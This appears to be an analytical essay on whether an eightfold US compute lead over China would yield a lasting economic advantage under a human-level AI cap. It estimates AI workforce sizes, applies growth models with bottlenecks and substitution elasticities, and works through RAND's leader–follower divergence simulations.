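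Two of those inputs now look wrong, but in opposite directions, so the final figure still looks plausible, mostly by luck. Agents use far more than 100 tokens a minute. At GPT-5's rate on software tasks, the trillion tokens an hour would support only 1 to 10 million workers. But the calculation also assumes each chip generates just 9 tokens a second, while a Blackwell chip running Kimi K2.6 on coding work generates about 1,800. The newer chip is much faster, and Kimi activates only a small part of its parameters for each token.

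Dean gave a much smaller number. He projected that the leading American company would run 300,000 copies in early 2027, each writing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Dean puts the early-2027 speed at about 20 times that of human thought, so those copies would match 6 million people. If human thought is instead equated with 50 tokens a second, they would match 1.4 million.

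The main reason for the low count is that the company gives its AI researchers only 6% of its compute. Dean did not expect the share to go higher, because research labour would already be abundant and extra researchers would lack the compute to test their ideas. The forecast also assumed a very large model, the equivalent of 10 trillion parameters all in use at once. Its hardware estimate has held up well and was, if anything, too low. It put the world's stock at the end of 2026 at 40 million H100-equivalents, while the 18 million B300-equivalents of American and Chinese users come to about 45 million.

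Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on the tasks that AI could then do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate was based on 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's electricity use that the company had 1.74 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. A separate calculation from its cloud bills gives 1.64 million. If half of the larger total were used for running models, the same method would give nearly 13 million workers.

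An older approach divides computing power by the estimated power of a human brain, 10^15 operations a second. For OpenAI in 2025, that gives only about 100,000 workers. This seems the wrong measure for this purpose, because a model doesn't have to work like a brain to do a person's job, and we can count the tokens it uses.

### Efficiency as a substitute for chips

A side can also enlarge its workforce through better software, because a cap on the quality of AI workers does not stop anyone from running them with less compute. In the formula, better software increases the tokens each chip produces or reduces the tokens each job needs.

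Some of the methods clearly don't reduce quality. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, keeping those that match what it would have written. Epoch AI finds that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Developers can also train a small model to reproduce a large one's performance. Dean expected such methods to shrink the leading company's model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, even as it became much more capable. A cap would forbid the gain in ability, so the whole saving could be used to run more AI workers. AI workers could also look for such savings.

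IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* argues that chips still matter as software becomes more efficient, because when algorithms improve, companies train larger models with more compute and also serve more users. Some people conclude the opposite, usually citing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that matched GPT-4 for about a tenth of the training cost. A cap at human level would rule out the larger models, but companies could still use every chip to serve more users or run more AI workers, so the argument holds as long as there is useful work for the workers to do.

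Greater efficiency can offset a deficit in chips. A follower with an eighth of the leader's chips can run as many AI workers if each one needs an eighth of the compute. A saving of that size is plausible. Aschenbrenner noted that Gemini 1.5 Flash, released about a year after the original GPT-4, was about ten times as fast, with similar scores on reasoning tests. If the compute needed per worker falls tenfold a year, an eightfold saving takes about 11 months. But the leader's workers would also come to need less compute, so the follower would have to stay 11 months ahead in software to cancel the hardware gap. Chinese developers are currently some months behind American ones in model quality.

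Being behind in quality doesn't prove that Chinese developers are behind in efficiency. Kimi K2.6 costs 7.5 times less per token than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it scores close to what GPT-5 achieved in August 2025. If AI were capped at about that level, Kimi might look like a bargain, but the price gap overstates its advantage. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit while Kimi's developer charges roughly what the model costs to run, which would cut the gap in running costs to less than four times. OpenAI's own smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, sells at a similar price to Kimi. American companies can also run Kimi on their own chips, because its weights are public.

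In 2024, Situational Awareness expected the American advantage in algorithms to become worth as much as having a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, and warned that China could steal it. If both sides end up with the same software, the ratio of their AI workers will again match the ratio of their chips.

### Why eight times the copies is less than eight times the expertise

Doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that research is different, because a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if someone can find different, useful work for them and combine the results.

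Copies are handicapped by their tendency to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may learn to make copies that think differently from one another. Copies also have an advantage over human staff, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this but sees no reason to think the number of useful researchers becomes unlimited.

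Some steps also have to wait for others. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adapts Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computers, to teams of agents. If *F* is the fraction of a job that agents can do side by side, *N* the number of agents and *E* the efficiency of their coordination, the team works faster than one agent by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − F) + F / (N × E))

With *F* and *E* both at 0.8, 16 agents work 3.8 times as fast as one. A leader with 128 agents on the same job would work 4.8 times as fast as one, so having eight times as many agents makes it only 26% faster. The speedup can't exceed 5 times, however many agents the leader adds, because a fifth of the job has to be done in order. These values are illustrative, and nobody knows *F* for most real work.

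A side with spare compute can get round part of this by running fewer, faster copies. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt that *k*³ parallel copies can be exchanged for one copy that is *k*² times as fast. With *k* = 2, a leader with eight times its rival's compute could have the same number of workers, each thinking four times as fast. The exchange may be worse in practice. In Dean's calculation, the same thousand specialised chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option gives 30 times the speed but 440 times fewer copies. Under Steinhardt's rule, the same speedup would mean only about 164 times fewer. Faster thinking also doesn't shorten experiments. Trammell notes that more compute lets researchers run more training runs at once, but finishing each one sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

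Experiments with agent teams support much of this. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and computing budget. The largest improvement over a single agent was 80.8%, on financial analysis that divides easily into parts. On planning tasks, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked their work.

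Kim and colleagues tested teams under harsher conditions than a side with a compute lead would face. They held the total budget fixed, so each member of a team had less to work with, whereas a side with more chips can add agents without giving its existing ones less compute. Their statistical model also explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best.

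Studies that do add compute find gains that shrink quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working separately achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved. Between 10 and 20 agents, each extra agent added 1.27% to the score when they worked in teams, against 0.64% when they worked alone. With 100 agents, several medium-sized teams did better than one big team or 100 agents working alone. At equal cost, teams of ten built on a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, also overtook individual agents running the much stronger GPT-5.6-sol. So a larger number of well-organised agents can make up for some lack of quality, and a capped workforce could produce better results than any of its members could alone.

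Results on research tasks are more mixed. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) ran four agents in parallel on four problems. They beat a single agent by 21% on a programming-contest puzzle but did no better on an AI research task. On the puzzle, the second half of the budget improved their average best score by only 1.2%. Progress still levelled off when agents could communicate, though teams that periodically discarded their accumulated history did better.

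Duplicated work is one reason. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while working on libexpat, software for reading structured documents. Within 13 minutes, two of them had built the same two features, and neither second version improved the best score. After the first overlap, one agent posted a note claiming its next job, but the other did that job too, because it would see the claim only if it reread the right note. Assigning roles seems to work better than sharing notes. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote code for AI chips that ran with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than code written by agents exploring independently.

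Much larger teams exist, but there are fewer comparisons to judge them by. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that OpenAI had about ten thousand agents running at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Human researchers chose which version of the problem each group worked on and carried insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we don't know how much using ten thousand helped. *Avalon-M1* also cites two studies of how results change with the number of agents. Qian and colleagues (2025) linked more than a thousand agents and found logistic growth, in which results improve faster and faster at first and then level off. Anthropic gave teams of one to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents tasks lasting 24 hours, and scores rose with team size, but by less and less.

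A side with less compute can partly make up for having fewer AI agents by running them longer. In the scaling law fitted to teams of AI research agents in *AIRA_2* (2026), performance rises with both the number of agents and the hours they run, and extra agents add less when the run is already long. Having a small team therefore hurts that side less if it can wait for an answer than if it needs one within a week.

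All these limits apply to putting more workers on one problem, but a country has many problems to work on. The leader can keep its teams at a sensible size and run eight times as many of them on different weapons, drugs or programs, with each team progressing about as fast as one of the follower's. Routine work such as answering customers or processing insurance claims comes in separate pieces, so 80 million workers can do close to eight times as much of it as 10 million, provided there is enough of it to do.

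## Turning AI workers into economic output

In the simplest case, an AI worker can replace a person in any job, so a country's labour is its human workers plus its AI workers. In the running example, American AI workers supply as many hours as 336 million people, and Chinese ones as many as 42 million. The United States has a human labour force of about 170 million and China one of about 740 million. Adding the AI workers gives the United States the equivalent of 506 million workers and China 782 million, so the United States would have only 65% as much labour as China despite having eight times the compute.

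If both sides had 100 times as much compute, the totals would be 33.8 billion and 4.9 billion, a ratio of 6.8 to 1. More compute brings the ratio closer to 8 to 1, but it can't reach that as long as people add anything to the totals. The two totals are equal when each side has about 1.9 times the compute in the example, so doubling both sides' compute would more than offset China's advantage in people.

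The absolute number of AI workers therefore matters a great deal here, although it did not affect the ratio between the two AI workforces. At the previous section's lowest estimate, about 2 million American copies, the United States would have a quarter of China's total labour. At the highest, nearly 3 billion, it would have more than five times China's total.

The figures for people are much firmer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the American labour force at 169.8 million in August. The 740 million for China is the number of people in work in 2023, from Trading Economics' *Employed persons*. TrendForce's *China* (2026) gives 725 million for 2025. Unlike the Chinese count, the American one includes the unemployed. None of this changes much, and with 725 million Chinese workers, the American total is 66% of China's.

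A headcount ignores how much each worker produces. Figures for 2019 in Qian and Liu (2025), *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, work out to $135,000 of output per American worker and $19,000 per Chinese worker, a gap of about seven to one. China's output per worker has since risen to about $28,000, based on the total output of $20.13 trillion for 2025 reported in China Services Info's *Employment rate remains stable in 2025*. Market exchange rates also exaggerate the gap, because many things cost less in China. But the gap is still far too large to ignore, and its effect depends on what causes it.

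If the gap in output per worker between China and the United States comes entirely from skills, it applies only to human workers. China's people would produce a seventh as much as Americans, but its AI workers would produce as much as American ones because they have the same skills. If the gap comes instead from each country's technology, management and infrastructure, China's AI workers would also produce a seventh as much as American ones.

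| How workers count | American to Chinese labour in the example | With 100 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All equally | 0.65 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Chinese people at one-seventh | 3.4 to 1 | 7.8 to 1 |
| Chinese people and AI workers at one-seventh | 4.5 to 1 | 48 to 1 |

The 48 to 1 ratio is hard to believe because it requires Chinese firms to stay as far behind with billions of expert AI workers as they were without them. The second row seems closer to the truth, at least for work done on a computer. If so, the headcount understates the American position today but gives roughly the right long-run ratio.

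### Sharing the machines

Workers also need capital, meaning machines, buildings, vehicles and the like. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study of competition between a leader and a follower in AI, uses a standard formula for this:

Y = K^a × (XL)^(1−a)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is the combined labour of people and AI workers, and *X* is the level of technology, which makes each unit of labour more productive. The exponent *a* is capital's share of income, often about 0.3. AI workers count as labour in the formula, even though firms buy them much as they buy machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes such "artificial labour" as labour-like in production but capital-like in ownership.

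If the two countries have equal technology and capital, a 6.8-fold lead in labour multiplies output by 6.8^0.7, or about 3.8. Nearly half of the lead disappears because the extra workers have to share the same machines. Assuming equal capital favours the United States. Qian and Liu estimate the 2019 capital stock at $99.6 trillion in China and $69.1 trillion in the United States, which would reduce the output lead to 3.4.

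The shortfall should shrink over time. When many workers share few machines, the return on each machine is higher, so investors build more of them until the return falls back to normal. Once both countries have the same amount of capital for each unit of output, the capital ratio equals the output ratio. Under the formula, both then equal the labour ratio, so the output lead rises from 3.8 to the full 6.8.

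Sytsma models both a fast case, in which capital markets respond quickly to differences in productivity, and a slow one, in which each side builds up capital from its own savings. In the example, American labour grows about 199-fold, so the capital stock would have to grow from $69 trillion to nearly $14,000 trillion to keep pace. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, covers much less automation. Even in its extreme scenario, the American capital stock in 2030 is only 56% larger than it would be without AI. So for some years after AI workers became plentiful, 3.8 would be a better guess than 6.8.

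AI workers could shorten the wait if they had robots to do the building. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that doubling the industries that make AI and robots would more than double output, because there would be twice as many factories and the larger AI population would find at least some ways to run them better. Until there were enough robots, AIs could design them and manage the people who assemble them. A cap at human level would not prevent this, since people already design robots and run factories.

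### When some work has to wait

So far we have assumed that AI workers could do every job. In practice, much work also needs a body, a building, a power supply or time. If a laboratory can test only 100 new materials a month, AI workers who propose 800 a month won't get more of them tested than AI workers who propose 100, though the laboratory can choose better candidates. Economists call inputs *complements* when more of one is worth little without more of the other. The input in short supply is the *bottleneck*.

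The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is 2, firms respond to a 1% fall in one input's relative price by using 2% more of it relative to the other. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements, and no amount of the plentiful one can make up for a lack of the scarce one.

A small case shows how much depends on this number. Let a third of an economy's work be office work that AI can do, *R*, and two-thirds be physical work, *N*, with both starting at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is

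Y = 1 / (1/(3R) + 2/(3N))

If the follower has 10 times its original office labour and the leader has 80 times, with physical work unchanged in both countries, the follower's output rises to 1.43 times its original level and the leader's to 1.49 times. The leader then has eight times as much office labour as the follower but only 4% more output. The results are very different at other elasticities.

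| Elasticity | Follower's output | Leader's output | Leader's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 2 times |
| 10 | 3.8 | 25 | 6.5 times |

This elasticity therefore matters at least as much as the number of chips when estimating the value of a compute lead under a human-level cap. Serious economists disagree about it by more than enough to change the answer.

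### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, is the best-known advocate of a low value. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his observation that a desk today holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Jones explains this with *weak links*. The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, however good its other parts were. Likewise, computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Jones, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026).

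Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a model of the whole economy, with an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks. If tasks that now account for a share *s* of the economy suddenly cost nothing and became unlimited in supply, output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity. As an illustration, Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of the American economy. An infinite supply of it would then raise output by less than 20%. Even if infinitely productive machines did 95% of all tasks, output would rise only about 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually slow to the rate at which people got better at the last 5%.

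Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, which allow AI to speed up research as well as production, give very different results depending on how fast automation improves. If it continues at its historical pace, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, then explodes before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. Jones and Tonetti accept that AI could bring explosive growth, but they think most of the gain comes after the last few weak links have gone, which takes decades.

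The historical half of the paper relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks had been automated in each period, an approach the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the paper's lower bound on how much faster machines improved than people did in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

A more important objection here is that the model has no AI workers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a reply to the paper, proposes adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI. These workers would directly relieve the model's constraint on growth, which is the slow improvement of human labour. The reply also points out that the model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas firms would have good reason to aim it at the bottlenecks. Both objections seem right,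 but digital workers would relieve only bottlenecks in tasks they can do, and physical tasks such as surgery and construction would need robots.

### Growth at the pace of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion by assuming that computers can eventually do all valuable work. He calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't keep growing without either more of it or an enormous rise in its value. Energy production, logistics and science are likely examples. He calls other work, such as crafts or hospitality, *supplementary* because the economy can grow without more of it.

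The argument runs as follows. If people alone did some piece of bottleneck work, its supply would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and it would become extremely valuable. Moving compute to it would then pay, whatever the computing cost. So the economy eventually automates every bottleneck, and a person doing that work is worth the compute he or she saves. In the case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

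Y = A × (Q + H)

where *Q* is the total amount of compute, *H* is the compute that it would take to replace the human workforce, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. This is the same sum of people and AI workers as in the simplest case, but Restrepo derives it from an economy full of bottlenecks. As compute grows, *H* becomes negligible, output grows at the same rate as compute, and an eightfold lead in compute becomes an eightfold lead in output.

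A compute lead produces a larger output lead if AI also does science. In Restrepo's model, AI research improves technology, which makes all the compute used in production more productive. Korinek and colleagues use a long-run value of about 0.35% more ideas for each 1% more research. With that value, Restrepo's formula turns an eightfold compute lead into an output lead of about 17 to 1. This result depends heavily on neither side learning from the other's discoveries. Growth also remains limited by compute, and Restrepo finds that it explodes only if the supply of compute does.

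The weakest step is physical work. Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever machines a job needs, and suggests interpreting *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption. Moravec's paradox is that things people find easy, like walking through a cluttered room, are often hard for machines. If even one essential physical task cannot be automated, people remain necessary no matter how much compute there is, and weak links again limit the economy's output.

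### The case for fast growth from ordinary minds

Some forecasts of rapid growth don't assume robots or superhuman AI. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates the effect on output if AI did only the work that people can do entirely from home. For the paper, the language model GPT-4o classified 34% of the tasks in a large American database of occupations as remote. With 100 to 1,000 times as many remote workers, output would double if the elasticity of substitution between remote and other work were 0.5, and rise more than tenfold if it were 10. The author thinks the larger increase is more likely.

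At an elasticity of 0.5, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 50%. Most of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from what happens to the people AI replaces. Epoch AI assumes that half of them move into physical work, which eases the bottleneck, and it is sensible to include this shift.

The high elasticity of 10 has weaker support. In 2020 about a third of American workers suddenly shifted to working from home, but output fell by only about 9%, and much of that fall may have come from people leaving work altogether. Epoch AI infers that remote work can easily replace work done in person. But the pandemic mostly showed that people could do their existing office jobs from home, not that more office work could replace nurses or lorry drivers, who mostly kept going to work. Epoch AI accepts that many tasks may have been remote all along, and replies that AI could then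 take over even more of the economy. That is a fair point about the size of the gain, but it doesn't support an elasticity of 10.

Epoch AI also cites better evidence, which is estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labour. Most range from 1 to 3, and correcting for the tendency to publish low values suggests about 4. But these estimates cover mixes of workers close to today's, not an economy with 100 times as many analysts and the same number of plumbers.

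The number of extra workers matters too. A hundredfold increase in American remote labour would take about 5.8 billion full-time workers, 17 times the AI labour in the running example. China would need about 25 billion, roughly 600 times its AI labour, if 34% of its work is also remote. The true share is probably lower, since more of its workers are on farms and in factories. The leader would therefore get most of this boost years before the follower, even if the follower eventually caught up.

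*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, calls slow automation one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but concludes that it is unlikely to succeed because automating the final tasks removes the final bottlenecks. *GATE* (2025), a growth model that includes bottlenecks, assumes a fixed elasticity of substitution between human and AI labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It also leaves out rules that might reserve some work for human lawyers or judges. The fixed elasticity is a serious limitation, since the real one probably rises over time. A firm with one workshop can do little with a thousand new AI engineers this month, but over ten years it can build more workshops, buy robots and redesign its products to need less handwork.

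That suggests both camps could be right, but about different periods. In the first few years, low elasticities like those of Jones and Tonetti seem more plausible, and a compute lead of 8 to 1 might raise the leader's relative output by a few per cent, or perhaps a few tens of per cent. If capable robots follow, Restrepo's result becomes the better guide, and the output lead grows towards the size of the compute lead. It is unclear how long the first period would last.

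### Factories and robots

If physical work is the bottleneck, China has the advantage because it has more physical capacity. TrendForce counts 205.8 million people working in Chinese mining, manufacturing, construction and utilities at the end of 2025, more than the entire American labour force. According to Qian and Liu, China's capital stock grew from $39.3 trillion in 2010 to $99.6 trillion in 2019, while America's grew from $61 trillion to $69.1 trillion. China also installs about 52% of the world's new industrial robots each year.

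In the earlier example, the follower could also have 1.5 times as much physical capacity as the leader, roughly the ratio of their capital stocks in 2019. If the leader still has eight times as much office labour and the elasticity is still 0.5, the follower's output is 2.09 and the leader's is 1.49, so the follower is 40% ahead. Adding AI workers could not close this gap, because even an infinite number would raise the leader's output only to 1.5. At an elasticity of 10, however, the follower's extra physical capacity would hardly matter, and the leader would still produce nearly six times as much.

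These figures probably make China look somewhat stronger than it is. A capital stock includes apartment blocks as well as machine tools, and China built many apartments in those years. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, so an AI worker couldn't simply use one to wire a house. But the companies that make and maintain those arms have suppliers, technicians and production lines that would help them build more general robots. China might then get physical output, including cars and weapons, from each AI worker sooner than the United States could.

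Qian and Liu simulate the contest and find that China could catch up with or even partly overtake the United States. Their result deserves little weight here, because they estimate the number of AI agents from the number of people who use AI, which gives China 149.5 million agents at the start and the United States 44.5 million. A count based on compute would reverse the order, since a person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day uses far less compute than an agent that works all night.

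### What shows up in the statistics

AI's measured effect on national output was still small in 2026. Korinek and colleagues describe its effects on the labour market as relatively muted so far, despite rapid growth in use. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, and those firms employed 32% of workers. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that by August 2026, one in five American workers was using AI for tasks they would once have given to another person.

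Epoch AI estimates that official figures understate American growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. But that income comes from selling chips, so it is a poor measure of how much the AI running on them produces.

One would expect AI to have only a small effect on overall productivity at this stage. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, and that people used it in about 10% of those cases, so AI was involved in about 1.4% of the work. Field trials and data from leading firms suggest productivity gains of roughly 35% to 57% on such work. Since labour receives about 60% of national income, their formula gives a rise of only 0.25% to 0.4% in overall productivity, which would be very hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations.

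The same 1.4% provides a check on the worker numbers. It corresponds to the work of about 2.4 million Americans, less than 1% of the 336 million workers calculated from the chips in the running example. Some of the difference is because companies also use compute for training and research, but most of it is probably because today's AI systems can't yet do everything a worker does and firms haven't reorganised around them.

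We can't infer much from present data about a world of full human-level AI workers. The three scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' paper start from the same conditions in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027, yet they raise American output in 2030 by 1.6%, 8.3% or 32%. Even the extreme scenario has AI doing only 30% of the economy's work and doesn't account for rapid progress in robotics.

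Wages may give an earlier signal than output. In the extreme scenario, pay in cognitive jobs is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other jobs is 34% higher. If electricians' wages began to rise relative to analysts' wages on anything like that scale, it would be good evidence that AI workers had become plentiful and that physical work was limiting economic output.

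## Testing whether the lead grows or fades

A country that earns money from its AI workers can buy more chips, run more AI workers on them, and earn still more. This *reinvestment loop* is the main economic reason to expect a compute lead to grow even after AI has stopped getting smarter. But the follower also buys chips and copies what it can from the leader. Every leader begins with a *first-mover advantage*, a temporary lead gained by acting early. Whether that lead grows or fades depends on whether reinvestment widens it faster than the follower's catching up narrows it.

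Sytsma's RAND study has the fullest model of this contest. Sytsma says a country has a "decisive economic advantage" when its lead over a rival is widening by itself, whatever the lead's size. A country only 5% richer than its rival could have this advantage, and one 50 times richer would lack it if the gap were closing. Sytsma adds that having the advantage does not imply that a country can coerce anyone or that the result is permanent, since conditions can change.

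### The three gaps

The model tracks each ratio between leader and follower as its natural logarithm, called the log gap. The log gap is 0 when the two sides are equal and 2.08 when the leader is ahead 8 to 1. Halving a log gap of 2.08 reduces the lead to 2.8 to 1.

The technology gap, *x*, is how much more each of the leader's workers produces, whether person or AI. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more widely the leader has put AI to work. The hardware gap, *h*, is the leader's extra capacity to run AI. With a dash for the change per year, the equations are

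x' = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)

z' = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

h' = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

How the technology gap changes depends on any outside advantage the leader has in research (φ), the gap's current size (λx), and what the leader learns from running AI at scale (β). The leader can learn only from AI it has the chips to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps.

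The deployment gap also depends on an outside advantage (ξ). The gap widens when better technology makes AI worth using in more places (ρ), and narrows as the follower adopts AI too (λz). The last term (τ) restrains the gap only when deployment has got ahead of hardware.

The hardware gap depends on outside advantages such as control of a supply chain (ψ), how strongly a lead in income, *y*, turns into extra chips each year (μ), and how fast the follower catches up (λh). A λ of −0.14 would close half of a log gap in about five years. The simulations let the outside advantages last 3 to 24 months and then fade, to show what happens to a lead without them.

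Income follows from the production formula in the previous section. In Sytsma's fast case, where capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is *x* + *z*. When chips are scarce, a side can't deploy more AI than its hardware can run, so the income gap becomes *x* + *h*.

### When a gap widens by itself

The simplest way to get divergence is a positive λx, meaning that a larger technology lead grows faster than a smaller one. This is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds better AI.

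Divergence can also happen when every gap would shrink if left alone. If chips are plentiful, widespread use of AI improves the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. This deployment loop overcomes the follower's catching up when

β × ρ > λx × λz

Suppose the technology gap decays at 15% a year and the deployment gap at 20%. These rates multiply to 0.03, so feedbacks of 0.2 each, which multiply to 0.04, would be enough to make the lead grow.

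If chips are scarce, the reinvestment loop matters instead. Income buys hardware, hardware runs more AI, the extra AI improves technology, and technology raises income. With fast capital, this loop causes divergence when

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ)

A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can slow a poorer follower more, which is why Sytsma describes hardware as a possible moat. Slow investment doesn't necessarily prevent the two sides from diverging either. When chips are plentiful, slow investment only delays the divergence.

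A lead can grow even without superhuman AI. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, an AI worker produces no more than a person and all three gaps decay at 20% a year, yet over 20 years the income gap widens about as much as in the intelligence-explosion example. This requires very strong feedbacks, with β and ρ both at 0.9.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of most of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The runs covered eight settings, combining fast or slow capital with four lengths of initial advantage. In each setting, the gaps eventually closed in 20% to 24% of runs. About half of all runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. Starting from equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's to open a gap that large in 20 years.

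The remaining 28% or so of runs count as divergent, but after 20 years the leader in these runs was on average only about 30% richer. A gap that widens by itself can therefore grow too slowly to matter to anyone now in office.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 involved self-improving technology, 80 the reinvestment loop and 2 the deployment loop. The deployment loop is rare because growing deployment soon uses up the spare hardware. According to Sytsma's summary of the study, the median time to reach the gap was about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

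These shares depend partly on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so reading them as probabilities would be a mistake. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5% of that range is positive. If the range had been −0.50 to 0.30, only 37.5% of it would have been positive, and far fewer runs would have exploded.

The upper limit of 0.50 comes from multiplying three guesses: that automated research would make AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this improvement matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.2.

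Under a human-level cap, nobody may use AI to build smarter AI, so the relevant runs are mostly those with a negative λx. There should be about 1,500 of these. Every run with a positive λx diverges in this model, so the converging runs must all be among these 1,500 and make up more than half of them. Only 82, or about 5%, reached a 100-fold gap. That 5% shows how much of the headline result comes from technology that improves itself, though it isn't a probability either.

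### Intervening late

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was already five times richer. In full-stack denial, the follower tries to slow the leader's research and hardware expansion together, for instance by restricting chips and other supplies. In ecosystem containment, it uses measures such as certification rules and purchasing bans to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each strategy prevented within the 20 years.

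| Strategy and strength | With self-improving technology | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without it. Starting strong denial earlier, at a smaller gap, helped a good deal in the explosive runs, where it then worked about a quarter of the time.

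The results in the right-hand column are encouraging for a follower in a capped contest, but they come from only about 80 runs. A bigger concern is that the follower may not be able to carry out such a policy. The United States and its allies control most of the chip supply, so China would need to control something else that American data centres can't do without.

### The reinvestment loop under a cap

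Sytsma doesn't publish a capped case, so what follows is our own calculation from the RAND equations.

Start by assuming no technology gap at all, now or later. Assume also that capital adjusts quickly and that both sides run every chip they have, so hardware limits deployment. The income gap then equals the hardware gap. With *d* for the log hardware gap, the third equation becomes

d' = ψ + (μ + λh) × d

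Without an outside advantage, the lead grows only if reinvestment, μ, is greater than the rate of decay, |λh|. In RAND's table of ranges, μ runs from 0.003 to 0.1 and the rate of decay from 0.1 to 0.37. At the very best for the leader, the two cancel and an 8 to 1 lead stays at 8 to 1. With any other values in the table it fades. (One passage in the study puts the slowest decay at 0.09, which would let the log gap grow by 1% a year at most and double in about 70 years.)

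If μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15, the log gap shrinks at 10% a year, and a lead of 8 to 1 falls to about 2.15 to 1 in ten years and 1.3 to 1 in twenty. At the midpoints of both ranges, the lead would shrink faster, to 1.4 to 1 after ten years.

A permanent outside advantage changes this a lot. Suppose lasting export controls add 0.2 a year to the log gap, enough on their own to make the leader's hardware grow about 22% a year relative to the follower's. The log gap then settles at 2, or a lead of 7.4 to 1, where this push balances the decay. The controls would preserve nearly the whole lead, but only while they stayed in force and kept working. If they ended, the lead would start to fade at the same 10% a year.

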